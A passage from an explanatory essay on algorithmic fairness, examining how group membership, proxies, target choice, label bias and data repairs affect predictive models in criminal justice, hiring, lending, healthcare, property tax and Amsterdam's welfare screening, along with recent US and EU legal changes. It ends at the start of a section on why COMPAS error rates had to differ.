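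Women accused of crimes are such a group. In many American jurisdictions, they reoffend less often than men of similar age, criminal history and substance use. Corbett-Davies and Goel examined data from Broward County, Florida, on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending without taking sex into account. Among people with a score of seven, more than 60% of men reoffended, compared with fewer than 50% of women. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, and this gap of roughly two points held across the range of scores. A judge who detained everyone above a fixed score would therefore jail some women who were less dangerous than men he released. If the tool took sex into account, he could detain fewer people, particularly women, without reducing public safety.

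Corbett-Davies and Goel report that some judges already mentally discount women's scores. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women. Eric Loomis, a man sentenced there, argued that using sex violated due process. In 2016 the state's supreme court rejected his argument because including sex made the scores more accurate. It did not decide whether the practice violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, so the case leaves open the objection most people would raise first, that a man and a woman with the same record get different scores.

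Deleting group membership from the data can also hurt a group because the group is small. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) gives the example of a hypothetical college that predicts applicants' performance from their SAT scores. Students from the majority hire tutors, take the exam several times and report only their best result. Students from the minority do neither. The same score therefore predicts different performance in the two groups, but a model that isn't given group membership has to make the same prediction from it for both.

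Suppose the groups are equally able, tutoring and retakes add 100 points to every majority score, and 90% of applicants belong to the majority. Suppose also that the model doesn't know each student's group and can only subtract the same number of points from everyone. Squared error is smallest when it subtracts 90, which leaves majority students overrated by 10 points and minority students underrated by 90, for an average squared error of 900. Subtracting 50 would make the errors equally large in both groups, but the average would rise to 2,500. Minimizing average error favours the majority simply because it has more members. If the model knew each student's group, it could subtract 100 points from majority scores and nothing from minority scores, and nobody would be misjudged.

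*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) goes further by training a separate model for each group, and shows that this can make predictions more accurate for both the majority and the minority. A small group may provide too few cases to train on, so the method also uses the other groups' data. Chouldechova and Roth mention that collecting more data on the minority can also reduce the problem, but the extra data are of limited use if the model has no information about group membership. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that many discussions of fairness call for both representative data and the deletion of group membership, and that these demands are in tension. If group membership added nothing to a prediction, a model trained on enough white men, and nobody else, would work for everybody.

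### What employers did when the box disappeared

Other policies try to help a group by hiding evidence about individuals. In Phelps's formula, a less reliable signal gets a smaller weight, w, and the group mean gets a larger one, so hiding this evidence should make employers rely more on race.

"Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Their supporters hoped to reduce unemployment among Black men, who are more likely to have a record. To test the effect, Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, submitted about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men for entry-level jobs in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such laws took effect there in 2015. None of the men had been to college, some had a criminal record, and each had a name strongly associated with Black or white people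 in government records.

J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* reports that employers who asked about criminal records called back 8.2% of applicants with a record and 13.4% of those without. At companies that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than Black applicants before the change and 45% more afterwards, according to early results reported in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Economics: Study Finds Employer Bias Increased After ‘Ban-the-Box’*.

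Agan and Starr attribute the increase to statistical discrimination, but the employers' inferences about who had a record don't look accurate. Suppose an employer who can't see a record treats the applicant as an average of someone with a record and someone without, weighted by how likely he thinks a record is. For the gap to grow from 7% to 45%, he would have to believe that about two-thirds of Black applicants had a record and no white applicants did. This calculation is only a rough guide, because an employer with a strict cutoff could react more sharply. The employers also made little use of a better predictor. Some of the fictitious men had a GED, a certificate for people who left school without a diploma, which predicts a criminal record much better than race does. Callbacks hardly depended on it, even though it was listed on the application and race had to be inferred from a name.

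In a research brief, Agan and Starr conclude that ban-the-box laws alone are counterproductive for reducing racial disparity. Lawmakers could combine them with stronger enforcement against racial discrimination, which has historically been difficult, or with tax credits for hiring people with records. Studies of actual employment have reached different results. The Washington Examiner's *Study: ‘Ban the Box’ Can Increase Racial Discrimination* describes work by Jennifer Doleac, who found that the laws made Black and Hispanic men without college degrees less likely to have a job, and by Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger, who found that they helped low-skilled Black workers and probably harmed women. Agan and Starr's experiment is better evidence of how employers respond to an application, because nothing else about the applicants differed systematically, but it can't show how many real people ended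 up in work.

Designers can produce the same effect by leaving useful predictors out of a model. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates risk from an applicant's neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. The bank then refuses applicants from a poor area who would repay, along with their neighbours. A bank might do this on purpose, to avoid lending to minorities, or because its engineers did not think to include better predictors.

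### Better technology, without race, in mortgage lending

If a lender may not use race, a more powerful model might matter mainly because it is better at inferring race. Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tarun Ramadorai and Ansgar Walther studied this using records of about 10 million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013. Stone Centre's *Predictably unequal?* explains that they estimated each borrower's risk of default with logistic regression, the traditional method, and then with machine-learning methods such as random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. About 65% of white and Asian borrowers looked less risky under machine learning, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

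The models' ability to infer race explained only a small part of this. Most of it came from flexibility, meaning that the newer methods can fit complicated relationships between the inputs and default. Flexibility alone can affect groups differently. Suppose 10% of borrowers with low or medium debts default and 40% of those with high debts do, whatever their race, with equal numbers of borrowers at each level. A straight line fitted to these figures predicts 5%, 20% and 35%. A flexible model predicts the true rates, so borrowers with medium debts look safer than they did under the straight line and those with high debts look riskier. If one group has more people with high debts, more of its members lose from the change, even though the model has learned nothing about who belongs to which group.

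Deleting proxies for race would therefore leave most of the difference in place. It isn't clear that a lender should go back to the old method either, because the study found that the new technology would let some people in disadvantaged groups get a mortgage for the first time. These findings are calculations about a hypothetical lender, based on loans that real lenders had approved, so they are less informative about people whom every lender turned away.

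### Using group data in training but not in decisions

Computer scientists have tried to get equal results from a model that never receives group membership as an input. During training, the algorithm uses each past applicant's group to measure how unequal the selection rates are, and it adjusts the model to reduce both inequality and errors. The finished model takes only the other inputs. Lipton and colleagues call these methods *disparate learning processes*. They are appealing because they seem to avoid both unequal treatment and unequal effects.

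A model that can't see group membership can equalize selection rates only by using proxies or by ignoring differences between applicants, for instance by accepting or rejecting everyone. In the hiring example, a model using proxies would favour people from the south of the city. That would help most of group B, but also the tenth of group A that lives there. The tenth of group B that lives in the north would not benefit, and some of them might lose their place.

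Lipton and colleagues show this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past employers had hired on work experience alone, and men had more of it. Women had longer hair, which had not affected hiring. A well-known disparate learning process brought men's and women's hiring rates close together by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, who would have been hired on experience alone, and accepted some long-haired men who would have been rejected.

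Few employers record hair length, so the team repeated the test with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The programme had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates. To imitate past discrimination, they relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining inputs, such as country and field of interest, revealed gender only weakly. Given one man and one woman, a model correctly identified which was which 59% of the time. The method still used these weak signals, and 43 students lost their place because of it, including five women whose applications resembled men's.

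*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that the method favours applicants to fields that women have often chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to fields with more men, such as machine learning. This disadvantages women who apply to male-dominated fields, so a remedy for unequal admission could help keep men and women in separate fields.

The method is also inefficient. For a fixed number of acceptances from each group, the most accurate choice is to accept the people in each group who are most likely to be qualified, which amounts to setting a separate threshold for each group. Any other choice replaces someone more likely to be qualified with someone in the same group who is less likely to be. A rule that doesn't use group membership has to favour people with traits that correlate with membership, so it can at best match the accuracy of separate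 thresholds, and only if it selects the same people.

In the admissions data, the model without any correction accepted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The disparate learning process raised this to at most 77.6%. Separate thresholds raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with a loss of less than one percent in accuracy. The differences were larger in some public data sets. In one that predicts who earns more than $50,000, the process selected women at 29% of the men's rate, while equally accurate thresholds selected them at 53%. In another, on credit-card default, the process cut accuracy from 82% to 74% and made the selection rates slightly less equal.

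Lipton and colleagues compare the two approaches only on selection rates, and the proof assumes that the designer knows everyone's true probability. With poor data, the advantage of thresholds could shrink. But their objection to the indirect method doesn't depend on how large that advantage is. The model favours people because they seem to belong to a group, which is what hiding the group was supposed to prevent, and its scores no longer estimate anything in particular. A designer using the method also has a reason to add inputs that predict only group membership, because they make it work better.

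### What American law allows

The reason to accept this inefficiency is legal. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, by race or sex, so they generally can't use the most accurate remedy. It is less certain whether a disparate learning process is lawful. Lipton and colleagues argue that if the proxies completely reveal group membership, the process deserves as much suspicion as a rule that uses membership openly.

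An employer that deletes the group variable may still be liable for disparate impact. Starting in 1955, Duke Power required workers to have a high-school diploma to be considered for promotion. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court held the requirement unlawful, whatever the company's motive, because it kept out most Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job.

*Ricci* limits what an employer may do after seeing such an effect. The Supreme Court held that New Haven could throw out its exam results because of race only if it had a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. The ruling did not stop employers from considering, before they give a test, how to make it fair to everybody. For someone building a model, this makes it safer to choose better inputs, a better target or a less unequal model in advance than to change the results afterwards.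 Lipton and colleagues think that disparate learning processes, whatever their other faults, fit this part of the ruling well.

Since April 2025, federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the rule from *Griggs*. Executive Order 14281, as quoted in The Leadership Conference's *Trump’s Executive Order*, aimed to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025) reports that in September 2025 the EEOC told its investigators to close every pending charge based on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department rewrote its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) deletes a ban on methods that "have the effect of subjecting individuals to discrimination". The departments of the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture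 and Labor made similar changes between May and July 2026.

In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also issued a final rule ending its use of disparate impact in lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, due to take effect after 90 days (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed in August (Appel, *FTC pares back disparate impact*, 2026). It argued that disparate-impact cases exceed its authority and in effect make companies decide by race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The EEOC has also revoked its guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records (Law360, *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*).

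Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. As National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains, a worker has to identify the practice that causes the unequal effect, and the employer has to show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. Private individuals cannot bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI, so the new regulations leave a larger gap there. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a case on disparate-impact liability that may also change employment law, according to Law360's *Employment Authority: High Court To Weigh Disparate Impact*.

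An employer who responds by no longer recording group membership would be making a mistake. Under the new Title VI regulations, organizations are still expected to collect racial and ethnic data, and the agencies say that unequal outcomes can still help prove intentional discrimination. National Law Review warns employers that the figures have become evidence for a more serious charge. An employer can still hide group membership from a model, but somebody has to keep the information to check what the model does.

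### What European law allows

A 2004 EU directive prohibited insurers from using sex to set premiums, but let member states grant an exemption where reliable statistics showed a difference in risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exemption, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down because it had no time limit and so could defeat the directive's aim of equal treatment. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have had to offer men and women the same terms on new contracts, however well sex predicts accidents or lifespan.

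Guidance from the European Commission allows inputs that are correlated with sex if they are risk factors in their own right. For example, a car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine even though more men drive such cars. This suggests a test for the proxies that Corbett-Davies and Goel found hard to define, which is whether the input still predicts the outcome among people of the same group. Engine size passes if women with powerful cars have more expensive accidents than women with less powerful ones, which the insurer would have to show. The address in the hiring example fails because northerners and southerners from the same group are equally likely to be qualified.

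Nobody can run that test without knowing who belongs to which group, but European data-protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health, though not sex. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception that let suppliers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to organizations that use high-risk systems and to suppliers and users of other AI systems and models.

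The processing is allowed only if it is "strictly necessary" and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, are inadequate for the purpose. The Parliament and the member states' governments raised the standard from the Commission's "necessary", as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The organization must limit access to the data it processes, must not pass them to anyone else, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

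Deletion works for an audit or a method that needs group data only during training, but it is hard to reconcile with a model that needs every new applicant's ethnicity to score her accurately, as the college's model would in the SAT example. The EU's equal treatment laws, not Article 4a, still determine which corrections are lawful. For now, the article mostly gives permission, because the duty to look for bias in high-risk hiring systems has been delayed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

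## What if the data measure the wrong thing, and what does repairing them cost?

So far the employer's records have been correct, and the people in them have resembled the present applicants. Real records often meet neither condition. Suppose he trains his model on the ratings that supervisors gave past employees after a year. The ratings may be the wrong target because they reward long hours, while he wants good work. Supervisors may try to judge the work itself but make more mistakes about group B. The records may include too few members of group B for the model to learn from. Or the inputs may reveal less about group B, as the noisier test does in Phelps's model.

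More data of the same kind solve only the problem of having too few cases. A model trained on a million ratings instead of a thousand will predict the ratings better, including their flaws. It will also learn exactly how little information a poor test provides, but that won't make the test more informative.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial models to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such models score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019; reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used models. They had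 its inputs, target and results, which outsiders rarely see together.

The model uses each patient's insurance claims from the previous year to predict their total medical cost in the coming year. The claims data include age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Patients who score above the 97th percentile qualify for the programme automatically, and doctors consider those above the 55th. Cost seems a sensible target, since sick people need more care and insurers record every payment.

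The team compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. To test calibration, they checked whether Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs and health. Their costs were nearly the same, averaging $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients at the median score. But Black patients were in worse health. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often a person sees a doctor, so the team also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

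This happens because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poorer patients may still find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also mention distrust of the health system and the way doctors perceive Black patients.

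A simplified example shows why accuracy doesn't help. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending on a white patient and $1,600 on a Black patient, and the programme admits everyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000. With a perfect cost model, the programme admits white patients who have four conditions, but Black patients only if they have five. With a less accurate model, it would apply this double standard less consistently.

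To measure the effect on admissions, the team replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This calculation shows how large the gap is, but it uses the conditions patients turned out to have, which nobody knows when the model scores them, so a real model could not close all of the gap.

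### Choosing a target is choosing an objective

The team trained three new models on the hospital's data to find out what a real model could do. The models differed only in their targets, and none used race. *Avoidable costs* are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
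|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at predicting the outcome its designers trained it to predict, but all three do reasonably well on every measure. Choosing one model over another can nearly double the share of Black patients, but a developer who compared only the models' accuracy might consider the choice unimportant.

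The right target depends on what the programme is for, so no amount of data can determine it. A hospital that ranks patients by total cost gives an expensive patient priority over an equally sick one who costs less, even if no one there would defend that policy. Such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and don't reduce costs overall, which is an argument for predicting avoidable costs or illness instead. Even a count of illnesses is only a substitute for benefit, since hospitals assume that the sickest patients will benefit most. To predict benefit directly, they would have to estimate how each patient would do with and without the programme.

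Doctors made the final enrollment decisions, but they corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random from each level of the score, they would have made up 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised their share to 26.9%.

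The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then helped it test a target that combined health with cost, leaving the inputs and training procedure unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The model still didn't use race, but the team needed patients' race to discover the problem and check the result. The repair was possible because the hospital had already recorded a better outcome for the model to predict.

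### Arrest as a record of crime

Judges have no such alternative. A judge deciding whom to release before trial wants to know who will commit a crime, but courts have records only of arrests and convictions. Computer scientists call the recorded outcome a *label*, and Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem *label bias*. American police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for minor offences such as drug use. A model that predicts arrests can therefore overstate the risk that Black defendants will reoffend.

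Suppose 30% of released defendants in each group commit a new offence, and the police arrest 30% of the offenders in group A and 60% of those in group B. The records will show that 9% of group A and 18% of group B reoffended. A model trained on these records will predict twice the risk for group B, and later arrests will match its predictions. But the same records would result if 15% of group A and 30% of group B reoffended and the police arrested 60% of the offenders in each group. A designer can't distinguish these cases by collecting more arrest records. They would need outside evidence of how many offenders escape arrest, such as a survey in which people report their own offences, and would have to trust the answers.

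Testing the model for fairness won't reveal the problem either, because most of the usual criteria compare its predictions with the recorded outcome. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) points out that a model can satisfy calibration or equalized odds and still preserve a bias in the records. For the same reason, measuring accuracy against arrests can exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by making the model fairer.

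Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution. Designers often predict arrests for violent crime instead, because researchers believe these reflect actual offending more closely. This also changes the objective, since the model no longer predicts the risk of theft or drug dealing. That may be an improvement if violence is the main reason to detain people before trial. But violent crimes are rarer, so the model has fewer examples to learn from.

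Past arrests are often inputs too. If the police arrest members of group B more readily, three earlier arrests indicate fewer offences in group B than in group A. A model given each defendant's group can learn to give group B's arrests less weight, but only if its target is accurate. When the target is also an arrest, the model learns that people with many past arrests will probably be arrested again.

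### Too few cases or uninformative inputs?

If the target is correct and a model still makes more errors about one group, the designer has to find out why. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's average error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance.

*Noise* is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs. *Bias*, in this technical sense, is the extra error of a model that is too rigid to fit the true pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. *Variance* is the extra error that comes from training on a limited sample, since a different sample would have produced a slightly different model. More cases reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only better inputs reduce noise. If the noise differs between groups, equalizing their errors requires either new information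 or making predictions worse than necessary for at least one group.

To separate these parts, a designer can train the model on samples of increasing size and see how the errors fall. They often follow the curve

error with n cases = α / n^β + δ,

where α and β describe how quickly the model learns, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5 in both groups, while δ is 15% in group A and 20% in group B. With 10,000 cases from group A and 100 from group B, the errors are 16% and 30%. Collecting 9,900 more cases from group B lowers its error to 21% and cuts the gap from 14 points to 5. Collecting another million would hardly change it.

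Chen and colleagues tried this on census records of 32,561 people, with a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. The model didn't receive gender as an input. It missed 45% of the women who earned that much and 39% of the men. Raising the number of training cases from 1,000 to 10,000 had reduced this gap by 40%. But the fitted curves suggest that about 4 points of it would remain with unlimited data, along with an 8-point gap in false positive rates.

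The team then looked for the people who accounted for the remaining gap. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. The difference was much smaller in other occupations. "Manager" may cover jobs with very different salaries, and the other inputs may be better at predicting which of these jobs a man has than which a woman has. If so, recording the exact job would help more than adding thousands of similar records.

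Having few cases from a group does not always make predictions for that group less accurate. In another test, the team used a model to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from notes staff wrote in the first 48 hours. White patients made up 71% of the sample, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3%. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. In a third test, on book reviews, the model predicted ratings less accurately when the author was a woman. Extrapolation from fitted curves suggested that more reviews from the less represented gender could remove the gap completely, but the team did not collect the extra reviews.

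The designer's choice of cases to collect also matters. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention commercial image programs that had difficulty identifying the gender of dark-skinned people, possibly because the training data included few such faces. If one picture in fifty shows a dark-skinned person, a company that keeps collecting in the same way needs 50,000 new pictures to get 1,000 of dark-skinned people.

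### Changing the records

When no better target is available, a designer can alter the training data, for example by *relabelling*, which means changing recorded outcomes that he believes are wrong. In the hiring example, the records list 40 of the 100 members of group B as qualified, and the model gives those who passed the test a 73% chance of being qualified. Suppose the employer learns that supervisors wrongly marked ten good workers from group B as poor, but not which ten. If he changes ten of the poor ratings at random, the estimate for those who passed rises to 77%. It rises to 91% if he assumes that the ten did as well on the test as other qualified workers, and to 95% if he picks all ten from among those who passed. He therefore can't correct the estimate just by knowing how many records are wrong. He could ask experts to re-examine every file, but that costs money, and the experts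 may share the supervisors' opinions.

*Reweighting* leaves the records as they are but makes some count more than others in the loss. A common method gives each combination of group and outcome the weight

number of people expected if group and outcome were unrelated / actual number.

Half of the 200 people in the example are qualified, so if group and qualification were unrelated, each group would have 50 qualified people. The 60 qualified people in group A therefore each get a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and the 40 in group B each get 50/40, or 1.25. Unqualified people get 1.25 in group A and 0.83 in group B. With these weights, the model assigns 80% to everyone who passed and 20% to everyone who failed, even if it has the group or the home address as an input.

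Reweighting assumes that the true base rates are equal, which the data cannot confirm. If prejudiced ratings caused the whole difference between the groups, the reweighted estimates may be closer to the truth than the original 86% and 73%. But if the ratings were correct, the original estimates were right and reweighting made the model worse.

| Fault | Does more data of the same kind help? | Repair | What the repair requires |
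|---|---|---|---|
| The target misstates what the designer wants | No | Predict a different outcome | A better outcome on record, and a decision about what matters |
| The target has more errors for one group | No | Different target, relabelling or reweighting | Evidence or an assumption about the true outcome, and usually group labels |
| The sample has too few cases from a group | Yes, if enough of them come from that group | Collect cases from that group | Money and group labels |
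| The inputs reveal less about one group | No | Measure something else | Money, and often intrusion into people's lives |

### Property taxes: fairer because more accurate

American counties tax homes in proportion to their value, which an assessor has to estimate because most homes haven't sold recently. But owners of cheap homes pay a larger share of their home's value in tax than owners of expensive ones. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), Smith, Harvey and colleagues studied 26 million sales between 2018 and 2023 and found this pattern, called *regressivity*, in 98% of counties. Corruption and legal limits on increases contribute, but the main cause is poor data and models.

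Poor data can have this effect because, in Phelps's formula, a weak signal leaves the estimate close to the average. Suppose the average home is worth $300,000, the weight w on the available evidence is 0.5, and the tax is 1% of the estimate. The assessor will value a $100,000 home at $200,000 on average, so its owner pays 2% of its true value. He will value a $500,000 home at $400,000 on average, so its owner pays 0.8%. If better data raise w to 0.8, the two owners pay 1.4% and 0.92%.

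Smith and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. For each of 2,059 counties, they trained one model on three characteristics of a home, such as its size and age, and another on every characteristic available. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of these. The team then added public Census data about the neighbourhood, such as income and education but not race, to existing assessments in 1,619 counties. Both measures changed significantly in 238 counties, and both improved in 229 of these. On average, assessments fell in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black. The Census data were free and described areas, so nobody had to inspect homes or question their owners.

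Even here, more accurate assessments are not necessarily fairer. Owners who think their assessment is too high can appeal. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but they mostly lower the taxes of people with expensive homes.

The result depends on two features of property tax. First, the target is close to what the law requires, because a home's market value is the price an unrelated buyer would pay for it. Second, fairness means taxing every home at the same share of that value, so a perfectly accurate assessment would also be perfectly fair. Smith and colleagues warn that trade-offs may be more common where models are near the limit of what the data allow. Most assessors are far from that limit. In a 2019 survey by their professional association,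 only 16% of offices used automated valuation models.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to repair its data in much less favourable conditions. Between 2019 and 2023 the city developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications its staff should investigate. An investigator may demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, and more than half of investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

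The training data had several of the faults described above. The target was whether an application had been "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was partly a matter of opinion. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the cases came only from people whom staff had already chosen to investigate. More than half of these cases were labelled investigation worthy, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If 7% of applicants deserved investigation and the inputs meant the same as in the training data, an applicant with a score of 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of deserving it.

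The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, which experts then checked without any consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women.

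The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others, and it did the reverse among applications not worth investigating. This removed most of the difference by nationality on the test data. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

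In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In November the city ended the project and went back to the caseworkers. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

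Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not why the bias changed direction. Nobody has established the cause. The weights corrected a pattern in one set of past investigations, and new applicants may not have followed it. With so few applications, chance may also have contributed. Privacy law prevented Lighthouse from seeing individual cases, so it had to rely on totals that the city calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

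The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting to correct for nationality widened that gap even before the pilot. Hans de Zwart, an adviser who opposed the project, had warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular district. Checking each combination requires more group labels, and each combination contains fewer cases.

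The city could have looked for better inputs, but in welfare that usually means scrutinizing poor people's finances and homes more closely, and the model was supposed to reduce that scrutiny. A council representing welfare recipients called the experiment disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, a scientific adviser recommended stopping the experiment because the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

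### What clean data leave in place

Suppose the employer's repairs all succeed. His target is the work he cares about, the ratings are correct, he has plenty of cases from both groups, and the test is equally informative about each. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, his model will still give different ratings to people from the two groups who have the same test result.

A perfect test would end this difference in treatment, because the employer would hire every qualified applicant and nobody else. But he would then hire 60 people from group A and 40 from group B, instead of the 56 and 44 he hired using the imperfect test. Better information widens the gap in hiring rates here because the imperfect test's mistakes favoured group B overall.

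Real differences between groups can work in the disadvantaged group's favor. At the hospital, Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions and white patients had 1.2, so a model that predicts illness correctly gives Black patients more places than their share of the population. Real differences can also result from discrimination. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes employers who are less willing to hire disabled people, which makes it harder for those people to repay their loans. The lender's records of who repaid are accurate, so there are no labels to correct. A decision-maker's own past choices may also have helped produce the outcomes he now records correctly, as in Coate and Loury's model.

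With perfect information, an employer who wants equal hiring rates has to hire people who can't do the job or turn away people who can, unless more members of group B become qualified.

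## Why can different definitions of fair prediction not all be met?

Even with clean data, the employer's test meets equalized odds but isn't calibrated. In 2016, a tool that was roughly calibrated but didn't meet equalized odds caused a public dispute in which both sides made a valid point.

### The COMPAS dispute

The tool was COMPAS, the risk score that takes no account of a defendant's sex. It does not use race either. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked whether the police arrested them again within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated every score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. A false positive here is someone who scored above 4 but did not reoffend. The counts come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

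| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

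ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to be flagged as their white counterparts. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, pointed to the last row, which shows that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. It called the unequal errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" when groups have different distributions of scores. The scores were also close to calibrated. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

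ProPublica accepted Northpointe's explanation as true but incomplete. The statistician Andrew Gelman told its reporters that such a system might be unbiased from a judge's point of view but biased from a defendant's.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly included too many reoffenders when preparing its data set, which raised the overall share who reoffended within two years from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorts the last row of the table. But correcting it hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

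### Why the error rates had to differ

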